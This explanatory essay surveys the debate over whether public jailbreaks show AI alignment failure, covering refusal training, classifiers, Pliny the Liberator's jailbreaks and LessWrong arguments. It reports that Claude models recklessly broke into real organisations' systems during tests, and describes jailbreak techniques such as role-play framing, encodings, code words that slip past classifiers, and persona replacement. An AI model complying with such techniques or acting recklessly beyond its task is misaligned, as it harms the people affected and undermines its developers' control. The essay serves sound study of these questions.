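# Do public jailbreaks show that AI alignment has failed? The debate among AI safety and rationalist writers

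## What is a public jailbreak, and who is arguing about it?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Users borrowed the word from the iPhone, whose owners once broke through Apple's restrictions to install software they chose. People who jailbreak a chatbot usually want text, such as instructions for making a drug or a weapon, working malware, explicit song lyrics, or a medical opinion. A jailbreak is public when the person who found it posts the result openly, often with the method, instead of reporting it privately to the developer.

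OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with training meant to make it decline illegal or harmful requests, and users found several ways round the training within a day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected them in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022). Some people framed the request as fiction or as a part in a play, and others told the chatbot that they were testing its filters. By the following spring, Alex Albert was running a website for jailbreaks called Jailbreak Chat. He told Fortune (2023) about a user's prompt that could get OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. OpenAI did not seem alarmed, and a spokesperson said the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did.

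### What a jailbreak has to get past

Two different safeguards can stand between a user and a forbidden answer, and a screenshot of the answer rarely shows which of them failed.

The older safeguard is refusal training, which rewards a model for declining harmful requests. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, so the model also learns from whatever that writing contains about chemistry or computer intrusion. The developer then gathers harmful requests, has people or other models score possible replies, and adjusts the model's internal weights to make refusal more likely. Nothing in this procedure deletes what the model learned earlier. Refusal is a learned response that is likely when a request resembles the training examples. A request in an odd format, or one spread over many turns of conversation, may not resemble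 them enough. Some newer models write out reasoning about the developer's policy before they answer, but that reasoning is also learned, and a clever input can steer it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how often trained refusals fail on their own. The researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to a casual user's chances, because the prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known. But trained refusals alone were clearly not much of a barrier to a skilled attacker.

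The newer safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic built its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content allowed and forbidden. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many example prompts and replies of both kinds, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and the researchers trained the classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and another checks the answer. With both in place, the success rate of the same kind of attack fell from 86% to 4.4%.

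Anthropic's first classifier system checked questions and answers separately. An attacker could tell the model to use harmless code words for dangerous chemicals, and the answer would look innocent to a classifier that had not seen the instruction. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a fix. A detector that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations to screen all traffic, and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier that sees the question and answer together. The first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The second adds about 1%, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Classifiers can also redirect requests instead of refusing them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened.

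Developers use both safeguards because they fail in different ways. Refusal training adds no computation while the model runs, covers any topic the developer chose to include, and remains in the weights when they are copied. But anyone who can talk to the model can try to get around its refusals. A classifier monitors the conversation from outside, so a role-play that works on the model may not work on the classifier, and the developer can retrain it against a new attack without changing the main model. However, a classifier blocks some innocent requests, covers only the subjects its builders listed, and protects only a model that runs behind it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without a classifier. Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for layering imperfect safeguards so that an attack must beat several of them and will probably be noticed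 on the way.

The subject of a screenshot therefore matters a lot. Anthropic says that before Fable 5, its biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of queries about biological weapons. Someone who got an earlier Claude model to write obscene lyrics had bypassed the model's refusal training, but probably not a classifier.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to comply with a broad range of forbidden requests. Anthropic defined the term more strictly in its Fable 5 announcement, as a prompt, script or harness (a program that feeds the model its inputs) that lets someone use the model as though it had no safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or circumstances, and the attacker has to rework it for each new one.

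A universal jailbreak is harder to tell from an ordinary one than the definitions suggest. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by classifiers and get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four participants eventually got answers to all eight questions, though nobody did in the first five days. Anthropic's judges ruled that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. They called a second borderline, because that participant had fed the model parts of an answer and had reworked the method for several questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not have a universal jailbreak under the contest rules. So a person can get past a safeguard on every test question and still lack what developers fear most, a method that others can use on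 any question.

Anthropic has since acknowledged that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a flaw that Anthropic called only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known public jailbreaker posts on X under the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, and earlier Pliny the Prompter, after the Roman naturalist. Pliny usually posts a jailbreak soon after each major model release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny published a working prompt at 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat (2024). In an interview with VentureBeat by direct message, Pliny claimed to have been jailbreaking models for about nine months and to do contract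 work that included some red teaming, meaning authorised attacks that test a system's defences. By the end of 2025, Pliny was also helping to lead a group of 28 hackers called BT6, and an associated Discord community had about 40,000 members.

The best independently confirmed case is "Godmode", a customised version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, which Pliny released on 29 May 2024. Journalists at the news site Futurism tried it while it was still up, and BGR, citing their account, reported that it gave them help with making a drug and hotwiring a car. OpenAI confirmed to Futurism that it had acted against Godmode for violating its policies. Neither the journalists' tests nor OpenAI's statement confirms every answer in Pliny's own thread, which included recipes for methamphetamine and napalm. OpenAI took Godmode down within hours, and Pliny's screenshots are most of what remains, as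 Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) noted.

The evidence for the launch-day break of GPT-4o is slightly weaker. VentureBeat reported that the prompt unlocked explicit lyrics and attempts at diagnosis from X-ray images, but did not mention testing it. However, Pliny had posted the prompt, so any reader with an account could have checked whether it worked. A later blog profile, *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, says the same break produced nuclear weapon plans. It cites VentureBeat and Pliny's post, but VentureBeat's article does not mention such plans.

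For other claims, the screenshots are nearly all the evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of models with downloadable weights, and Pliny announced a jailbreak on the first day. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) described images of the models giving instructions for methamphetamine, malware and the nerve agent VX. Such images can show that a refusal failed, but not that the instructions would work or go beyond what a search engine would turn up. Before the release, OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model towards biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous it could become in the worst case. It concluded that the model stayed below its threshold for high risk, so its decision to release the models did not depend on refusals holding.

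Pliny is also not among the winners of Anthropic's 2025 challenge, the one contest in which a developer graded the entries. On Latent Space's December 2025 podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny blamed interface bugs, faulty judging and shifting rules, and said the reason for sitting out the prize money was that Anthropic would not open-source the data participants generated. That reason is principled and fits with how Pliny behaves elsewhere, but the contest still doesn't confirm Pliny's skill against classifiers in particular. In the 2024 interview, Pliny had named systems with strict content filters, which wipe the whole conversation, as among the hardest to break.

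Pliny gives several reasons for publishing jailbreaks, and they are not all consistent. Pliny described to VentureBeat an intense dislike of being told that something is off limits. Pliny also thinks the public should know what current models can do and be able to use them for humour or for medical and financial analysis, and that taking the "chains" off AI systems now would make a later conflict between humans and sentient machines less likely. Finally, Pliny calls open red teaming "a public service" that finds dangerous holes so that companies can patch them. This last reason is in tension with Pliny's belief that guardrails are "relatively fruitless", and with the boast, in the same interview, that no company had ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks. A reader can accept that publishing jailbreaks helps companies patch them without accepting Pliny's case against guardrails, or the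 reverse, and many of the people who cite Pliny approvingly want stronger safeguards.

### The writers who disagree

Much of the debate about what these jailbreaks mean has taken place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find how to do the most good with limited resources. People on both forums also write blogs and cross-post between them.

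Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, whose long reviews of new models regularly report Pliny's results. He concluded from the first day of ChatGPT that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and no tuning of the system's outputs will remove it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argued from the same events that the world's leading AI companies could not control their own products. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and is the best-known proponent of the view that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone.

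Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind much refusal training, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but has long been more hopeful than Yudkowsky about ordinary machine-learning methods. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both machine-learning researchers, are more optimistic still. They argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control, and they regard a jailbreak as another way for a person to control a model.

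### Three questions in one screenshot

These writers often seem to contradict one another when they are answering different questions about the same post.

A model is misaligned if what it pursues differs from what its developers intended. A successful jailbreak does not by itself settle whether this is so, because a model with the intended goals can still be tricked, just as an honest bank clerk can fall for a forged letter. Good behavior does not settle it either, since a dishonest clerk may follow every procedure while the manager is watching.

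A developer's ability to enforce its own rules depends on the whole product, including the classifiers, the monitoring and the power to close accounts. Enforcement can therefore improve greatly while the model's alignment stays the same. Anthropic reported that adding classifiers cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and this didn't change anything Claude itself had learned.

Whether publishing a jailbreak does good depends on factors outside the product, such as who reads the post, how quickly the developer can respond, and how much harm the unlocked answers could do. Godmode gave anyone who found the link access to a jailbroken GPT-4o, and BGR judged that people could probably have found the same information online, only more slowly. But publicly jailbreaking a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would give people something they could not have looked up.

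## Does a successful jailbreak show that the model is misaligned?

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander argued that successful jailbreaks do show misalignment. He wrote that OpenAI had put enormous effort into making the chatbot refuse offensive and dangerous requests, yet users still got around its refusals by asking in a silly dialect or an unusual encoding. No human would refuse a question in plain English and then answer it when asked in baby talk, so Alexander concluded that training had made something quite unlike a person look human on the surface. ChatGPT could also explain exactly why an answer was wrong and then give it anyway, even though some people had hoped that any AI clever enough to cause trouble would also understand what its programmers meant.

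Alexander expected OpenAI to patch most of these failures, but he used Redwood Research's work to explain why some would remain. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, had tried to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. Alexander wrote that it had needed about 6,000 corrected examples to halve the model's rate of bad responses, and that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, but it might never reach zero.

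Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day and answers 1% of them badly, or 10,000 a day. Suppose also that every 6,000 training examples halve that rate. After ten halvings, or 60,000 examples, the chatbot would fail about ten times a day. After twenty, it would fail three or four times a year. A company selling a chatbot could accept that, but Alexander was worried about later systems for which a single failure would be disastrous, and about systems clever enough to behave well in training and badly afterwards.

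Alexander somewhat misread the Redwood figure, however. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, writing 1,492 examples by hand and 4,904 with a tool that suggested word substitutions, and Redwood retrained the classifier on them. Afterwards the contractors needed 26 minutes to find each new failure instead of 13, according to Alexander's earlier article, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022). On ordinary stories the failure rate was already about 0.003%, and the extra training did not measurably change it.

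So Redwood's training slowed down attackers, which is closer to the problem of jailbreaking than Alexander's wording suggests. If every round of training doubled the time needed for an attack, ten rounds would turn 13 minutes into roughly 220 hours. But Redwood showed only one doubling, and once an attacker posts a working method, others can use it without spending that time.

### Why refusals might be so narrow

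In the LessWrong discussion of the same jailbreaks, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested why refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place. To predict internet text, a network has to learn something complicated and general, which many of its parts may come to depend on. When a developer later trains the network not to use an ability, training can succeed with something much simpler, such as a patch that recognises and declines certain requests, and it would probably find simple patches first. Yudkowsky said there was no way to know whether this was correct.

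Another commenter thought the patches were likely, but noted that people censor themselves in a similar way. A chemist who refuses to make poison still knows how to make it. Still having the capability is therefore not a sign of misalignment, and the puzzle is why the model's patches work so much worse than a person's. The commenter guessed that developers have far more data for teaching abilities than restraint.

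The philosopher Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, explains many jailbreaks differently, as conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers train models to follow. A person facing such a conflict can stop and work out which norm matters more. Millière argues that current training gives models only shallow habits of responding safely to certain prompts, and that models' ability to reason before answering has not solved the problem. Because he defines alignment by a system's behaviour, he counts a successful attack as a failure of alignment regardless of what happens inside the model.

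### The inner misalignment argument

A LessWrong post from early 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, makes a claim about the inside as well. Its author appears to be Jeremy Andreoletti, who answered critics in the comments. The argument has five premises:

1. Some requests are unambiguously harmful, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. The argument concerns only these.
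2. The training signal for such requests was correct. Nobody who rated answers marked a nerve agent recipe as a good one.
3. The model knows that these answers are bad. It has read enough of the internet to tell, and it apparently still knows while jailbroken.
4. AI companies have strong financial, legal and reputational reasons to fix the problem.
5. Models still comply when someone translates or reformats the request in ways that would not fool a person.

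One view is that the models never adopted the rule "don't help people cause serious harm" as their own. Instead, they learned narrower rules that happen to produce the same refusals on the training examples. This is inner misalignment, in which the training signal was right but the model learned a different rule from the one intended.

The author then uses this conclusion against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will absorb human values fairly easily because their training text is full of them. The author counts Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose among its supporters. The author argues that if alignment by default worked anywhere, it should have worked for the rule against helping people do serious harm, because that rule is simple and common in the training text and developers have reinforced it for years.

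This is convincing evidence against a strong version of alignment by default, in which good values hold up on any input. The claim about inner misalignment is less secure because it depends heavily on what the model knows. The post's main reason for thinking that a jailbroken model knows better is that its training data should have taught it to. But a model might recognise a harmful request when asked about it directly and miss the same request in disguise. Redwood's classifier made mistakes of this sort. In one case that Alexander described, a character had to press a button before a timer ran out or a crate would crush her legs. The continuation mentioned only that the timer ran out, and the classifier did not understand that this meant an injury, a mistake that a model with better comprehension would not make.

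The post addresses this objection in a footnote, arguing that jailbreaks are not merely a failure of adversarial robustness if models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. This argument holds only if the models do know the rule. It has some support, since models have become much better at reading since 2022 and people still jailbreak them.

The premise about the training signal is also open to doubt. Raters rewarded following instructions, even though they never rewarded nerve agent recipes. If Millière is right that jailbreaks exploit conflicts between norms, the training signal may be partly at fault because it didn't establish which norm should take priority.

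### Misuse, or control by someone else

A 2023 LessWrong post rejected this inference. It argued that getting a model to explain how to build a bomb is a technique for misuse, not an example of misalignment in the model. Nobody expects a kitchen knife to refuse uses its maker dislikes, and people don't meet that standard either, because con artists and salespeople regularly trick them into acting against their values. The author would still call their own grandmother aligned, in the sense that matters to someone worried about human extinction.

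Commenters objected to both comparisons. One asked whose wishes should count, since a user who gets a bomb recipe has what they wanted but the company that trained the model to refuse does not. Another said that a thief who steals a phone should not be able to unlock it with a doctored image, despite now being its user. A third thought the amount of provocation mattered, because someone who attacks people over mild insults is a violent person, while a grandmother who would become violent only if someone drugged her is not.

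The point about provocation is probably the most useful of these because it makes misalignment a matter of degree. A jailbreak that takes experts thousands of hours is then weak evidence about the model's character, while one that a user could stumble on by accident is much stronger. A screenshot of the final answer usually doesn't show how long the attacker worked or how many attempts failed.

Pope and Belrose went further than the misuse objection, writing in 2023 that it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". In a separate essay, Pope argued that the developer uses training to make the model behave one way, a user writes a prompt to make it behave another, and the model usually follows whichever was applied last. Pope compared someone who concludes from this that AI is uncontrollable to someone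 who watches table tennis and decides that the balls have an inner tendency to reverse direction.

*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply on LessWrong, accepted the point about jailbreaks but denied that it mattered. It said the argument Pope and Belrose were attacking was "not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning people who worry about human extinction. They fear a system that is more capable than humans and has different goals, and whether people can steer today's weaker models is poor evidence about that. The disclaimer was too sweeping, because Alexander had argued in 2022 that jailbreaks showed a failure of control, and the inner misalignment post later argued much the same.

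Pope's description seems accurate for an ordinary chatbot. A jailbroken model is doing what some human asked, and nothing in the exchange suggests that it resists human direction in general. But the user of a deployed model always acts after the developer has finished training it. If the last person to act gets their way, developers cannot rely on training to enforce any limit that a determined user dislikes. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats jailbreaks as alignment that happens while the model is running, and uses the idea as a framework for understanding safety failures.

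The description would also stop being reassuring if a model did the jailbreaking, because no human would then control the result. Other LessWrong commenters noted that an AI agent with a long-term goal would have a reason to look for ways round its own restrictions, or to jailbreak another model that stood in its way.

### Personas and deceived models

The longest exchange under the inner misalignment post was about what the word "aligned" can apply to. One commenter argued that a language model can simulate many personas and is not itself a single agent, and that only a persona has anything like goals. Many jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with another persona, so the assistant may remain aligned while the other persona answers the question. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the model as a whole is aligned, because alignment is a property of individual personas.

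Andreoletti agreed that alignment makes more sense as a property of personas, but replied that people need the whole model to be safe. Alignment by default is true only if it is easy to train a well-aligned persona and easy to make that persona dominant, even when users try to dislodge it. Andreoletti took jailbreaks as strong evidence that making a persona dominant is not easy. They are also evidence, though weaker, against the assistant persona itself, since some jailbreaks succeed without changing the character. The commenter accepted the point about dominance and mentioned research on keeping models in their default persona, which left the two disagreeing mostly about what to call the problem.

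One reader thought a well-meaning model could have been tricked, like the child in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* who destroys an alien planet because adults have told him the battle is a simulation. Another reader thought the comparison failed because Ender did not know he was doing harm, whereas a jailbroken model does. In this reader's view, we would call a person unethical if someone talked them into a murder they knew was wrong.

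The commenter who had raised personas then defended models that are deceived into helping. Some jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do, such as a sentimental tale about a dead relative. Such a story can work only on a system that responds to moral reasons, so its success suggests that the model has absorbed some morality and is merely gullible. This is a good argument about those jailbreaks, but it can't explain the ones that use strings of apparent nonsense, which give the model no false belief that would justify an answer. Nobody in the thread knew which kind was more common, though the commenter suggested that someone could find out from existing collections of jailbreaks. A count would help resolve this part of the dispute more than further examples from fiction.

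### What the Wolf theorem proves

The same commenter had opened by saying that mathematicians had already proved that jailbreaks can't be eliminated. The proof is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023).

They treat a language model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem assumes that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that text from the bad component stays distinguishable from text from the good one. β measures how strongly, on average, each additional sentence from the bad component indicates that the bad component is the source.

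A prompt made of such text works like evidence in a trial. The bad component starts with very long odds against it, and each sentence shortens them. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, and that the prompt need only have this length in sentences:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

For Meta's LLaMA family of models, they estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. For example, if log 1/α is 25, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 70 billion, and three sentences are enough to bring it out. Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence to the prompt. If refusal training works by shrinking α, it makes bad answers much rarer in ordinary use but hardly lengthens the prompt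 an attacker needs.

These estimates are rough because nobody can extract a model's true components. Wolf and colleagues instead used versions that they had fine-tuned to show traits such as anti-immigration views. They also found that an ordinary conversation is harder to exploit than a single prompt, because each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the good component.

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter said that the theorem lets an attacker raise the probability of any possible behaviour as close to 100% as they like. A second commenter called the proof silly and thought it showed only that a model can repeat something it has said before. The first commenter then reread the paper and rightly retracted their claim. The theorem shows that an attacker can push the model towards the average behaviour of its bad component. If that component scores −0.4 on average,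 the attacker is guaranteed a score close to −0.4, but not any particular forbidden answer. The second commenter was also wrong, because the theorem concerns a general tendency in the model's behaviour, not the repetition of a particular string.

The second commenter made the better point that encryption is useful even though every encrypted file has a password that opens it, because the password is so hard to find. The theorem shows that a short misaligning prompt exists, but not that an attacker can easily find one for a dangerous request. It also covers only the language model, and the first commenter acknowledged that the proof might not apply to a system with separate monitoring.

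The theorem gives only limited support to the claim that jailbreaks show misalignment. If its assumptions hold, a model with a tiny bad component can be jailbroken, just as a model with a large one can. In that case, we can infer very little from a successful jailbreak alone about how well aligned the model was.

### Misbehaviour that no user engineered

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and the philosopher Lazar, writing from outside the rationalist and AI safety communities, reach a similar conclusion in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They think people judge refusal training by the wrong test. Earlier language models produced bigoted text in response to innocent prompts, which made them unfit for a consumer product, and refusal training largely fixed this. It could never stop a capable adversary, who can pay someone to remove the training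 from a model with downloadable weights. It is one of several defences against casual troublemakers.

They limit the claim, however. For a chatbot that only writes text, they compare alignment to content moderation, where single failures usually do little damage. Once a model can read someone's email or act on its own, they think software security is the better comparison, because one failure may be irreversible. Alexander's fears were about the second kind of system, so the two sides disagree more about what today's chatbots show than about what future systems will need.

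If alignment is mainly protection against accidents, the best evidence of misalignment is failures that nobody tried to cause. In early 2023, users posted conversations in which Microsoft's Bing Chat aggressively insisted that they were wrong about plain facts. Commenters on the misuse post, which had dismissed jailbreaks, agreed that this was closer to a real alignment failure. The users had not tried to provoke the behaviour, and it helped neither them nor Microsoft.

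The cases from 2026 are more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no others. The testers wanted the models to carry out attacks, but not on real companies. They had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so nobody had bypassed any safeguards.

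In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt to conceal it. The models were in almost exactly Ender's position, since people had told them the targets were simulated. Anthropic did not think this excused the models, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

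The same standard would be sensible for jailbreaks. A model that acts on a plausible lie may have good values and bad information, but if it continues despite obvious signs of harm, the lie does not fully explain what it did. Applying this standard requires a full record of what the model saw and did, and people who post jailbreaks often publish only the forbidden answer. Anthropic has full records for its four incidents and has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluation organisation, examine them.

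## Do public jailbreaks put useful pressure on AI companies?

A jailbreak that proves little about a model's values could still push the model's developer to build better safeguards. People who argue that jailbreaks have this effect start from what outsiders can check.

A company that releases a model knows how it trained the refusals, which attacks its testers tried and how many worked, while outsiders know only what the company chooses to publish. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it said they resisted jailbreaks, according to Dataconomy. Readers had no way to judge that claim in advance, but Pliny posted a jailbreak within hours of the release.

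A posted jailbreak is also easy to check. One working prompt is enough to show that a safeguard fails, while showing that it works takes many failed attacks. Readers can try a public prompt themselves, so they don't have to trust either Pliny or the company. Finally, companies dislike looking careless in front of customers, journalists and regulators, so a public failure gives them a reason to make a fix they might otherwise have put off.

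Public jailbreaks could also help by giving developers attacks to train their models against. In the LessWrong discussion of ChatGPT's first jailbreaks, several people pointed out that this training needs strong attacks, which are expensive to produce. One commenter noted that 324 crowd workers had recently attacked a chatbot much like ChatGPT for Anthropic and had not broken it nearly as badly as internet users broke ChatGPT. Another replied that Anthropic's own staff had found role-play attacks through informal testing, so building a robust model was harder than breaking one. On this view, outside testing is most useful for finding out how bad the worst attacks are.

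A company can learn as much about a jailbreak from a private report as from a public one. Publication adds only embarrassment, so the case for posting jailbreaks openly depends largely on whether embarrassing companies changes what they do.

### Mowshowitz's coverage, 2022 to 2026

Mowshowitz has written about jailbreaks since ChatGPT's release, and his tone has changed more than his conclusions have.

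In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, published in December 2022, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the point of collecting the jailbreaks was to have fun and to learn "the full futility of this type of approach", meaning tuning a model's outputs. He saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards and expected those to be educational too. So he wanted people to see that patching would not work, rather than to press OpenAI to patch faster.

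By 2024 his weekly newsletter had a regular section called "The Art of the Jailbreak", with a one-line summary in the table of contents. In *AI #58* (April 2024) the summary was "It's easy if you try and try again." In *AI #95* (December 2024) it was "If at first you don't succeed, jiggle a bit and try again." He was joking, but he was also claiming that persistence is enough.

A month later, Mowshowitz had lost interest in Pliny's jailbreaks. After Pliny jailbroke Google's updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model in 24 minutes, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #100* (2025) that he hadn't been sure this was worth mentioning. "Going forward assume he does this every time," he told readers, and asked them to let him know if Pliny ever failed.

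Public jailbreaks put less pressure on companies if everyone expects every new model to be jailbroken within a day. A jailbreak then no longer distinguishes a careless company from a careful one, so neither has much reason to be embarrassed, and a model that resisted would be more newsworthy than one that didn't.

Yudkowsky made the same observation as an accusation when he wrote on X on 21 January 2025 that "No AI company on Earth can stop Pliny" for 24 hours. The quotation comes second-hand from *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, the unsigned profile that also credited Pliny with extracting nuclear weapon plans, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Yudkowsky was criticising the whole industry. Such criticism may help persuade legislators that companies can't control their products, but it gives no single company a reason to do better than its rivals.

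In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz reported that Yudkowsky had also proposed a stricter test of what safeguards had achieved. Yudkowsky defined an "alignment victory" as a case in which AIs could do some kind of damage but don't, because they are aligned or because good AIs defeat bad ones, and he didn't think there had been any. One person replied that at least one more person would probably have been injured or killed if Claude had willingly explained how to build bombs. Another guessed that without any safety training there would have been fewer than ten extra deaths. If those guesses are about right, public jailbreaks up to early 2025 did little harm because the safeguards they broke weren't preventing much. By the same reasoning, any pressure they created had not yet saved many people, and its value would have been as practice for more capable models.

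In February 2025 Mowshowitz was more impressed by Anthropic's defensive classifiers, which the company had just opened to public attack, though he had reservations. In *AI #102* (2025) he called the method "highly efficient whack-a-mole", since it seemed to work by collecting known jailbreaks and training against them. But he thought the drop in successful attacks looked like a solid marginal improvement, and that new attacks would get harder to find as Anthropic trained on more of them. He agreed with Anthropic's Jan Leike that many people would give up if they needed a new jailbreak for every question, but asked what would happen once an AI could write the jailbreaks. He also shared the pseudonymous writer Janus's suspicion that a company can narrow a problem until it seems to be making progress on it.

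Pliny's results in that contest were mixed by the standard of Yudkowsky's 24-hour challenge. Pliny beat a few of the questions very quickly, then got through the rest because of an interface bug. Mowshowitz thought the bug counted in many ways, but it didn't test the classifiers. So the company couldn't stop Pliny for a day if any forbidden answer counts as a failure, but it stopped everyone for five days if only a complete set of answers counts.

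By February 2026, at least one of the summaries no longer included the joke. The line in *AI #156 Part 2* was "UK AISI finds a universal method", referring to the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models. A company can dismiss an anonymous poster more easily than it can a government laboratory, and the laboratory doesn't need to embarrass the company in public to be heard.

### Did the first jailbreaks surprise OpenAI?

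Exposing a problem should have the most effect on a company that didn't already know about it. In December 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether OpenAI had known.

Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI "probably thought they were trying hard at precautions" but had nobody on its team who was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as the whole internet.

Christiano thought this showed a poor understanding of the situation. The attacks weren't hard to find, and OpenAI itself had warned that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". He guessed that OpenAI knew its protections were weak and released the model anyway, which he thought was reasonable. The forbidden information was easy to find with Google. OpenAI was probably most worried about bad publicity and about nudging users in bad directions, and neither was much of a danger if users had to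 go out of their way to get a bad answer. He thought OpenAI lacked a working strategy and that having more people look for holes would not produce one.

He also thought a public failure had benefits. If OpenAI tried to stop jailbreaks and visibly failed, the problem would become more attractive to researchers, and a competitor who made progress could compare its results with OpenAI's. In general, he wrote, it is "good for people to advertise their alignment failures". He saw some truth in the argument that OpenAI needed users to find the flaws, but suspected that people at OpenAI overstated it to justify releasing products faster.

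Yudkowsky replied that a company that didn't want people to think it had been surprised could say before a release that it knew of attacks that worked. To make this credible, it could publish hashes of the best four. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can practically work back from the code to the text, but anyone later given the text can check that it matches. The company would predict that the public would find these attacks within a day. Once they did, it would reveal the texts and its own results, unless the results were much worse than it had expected. If the public found something much worse than anything on the list, the company would treat that as a valuable lesson.

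This is the most useful idea in the exchange, because it would replace guesses about OpenAI's state of mind with a record anyone could check. But a hash matches only one exact text, and people who break a model rarely use the same wording as the company, so somebody would still have to judge whether a public attack belonged to a class the company had listed. A company could also commit to a few mild attacks and leave out the serious ones. Still, the scheme would take almost no effort, and it would distinguish failures a company had accepted from failures it had missed.

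Christiano was probably right about the facts. OpenAI's warning is hard to explain if he was wrong, and Anthropic's staff had easily found similar attacks on their own model. Yudkowsky said that much of his impression came from ChatGPT's insistent denials of abilities it plainly had. He had thought its trainers believed those denials, but later accepted that OpenAI hadn't trained the replies in detail.

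If so, the pressure argument is weaker in this case, because OpenAI knew about the weakness, had decided to live with it, and cared most about a kind of publicity that elaborate jailbreaks didn't produce. A screenshot of a chatbot abusing someone who asked an innocent question is more embarrassing than one of a chatbot explaining how to hotwire a car after an hour of coaxing, because the second mostly reflects on the person doing the coaxing. Companies that respond to embarrassment will therefore tend to fix the failures that look bad, which may not be the dangerous ones.

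### What companies changed

Among the cases these writers discuss, there is little direct evidence of a public jailbreak changing a company's safeguards.

ChatGPT's first weeks are the most promising example of jailbreaks leading to improvements. Besides the same-day signs of new safeguards that Mowshowitz reported, a LessWrong commenter said that OpenAI had used data from users to cut jailbreaks sharply and quickly. ChatGPT also sometimes marked a question in red as illegitimate but answered it anyway, and showed a button for reporting mistakes. The commenter took this as evidence that OpenAI had wanted the examples more than it wanted to block every bad answer. If so, the jailbreaks were useful as free labour for a plan OpenAI already had, rather than as pressure. Another commenter replied that a feedback button was the least one should expect from a company that hoped to solve alignment,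 and complained that OpenAI had committed to transparency about such questions but left outsiders to speculate.

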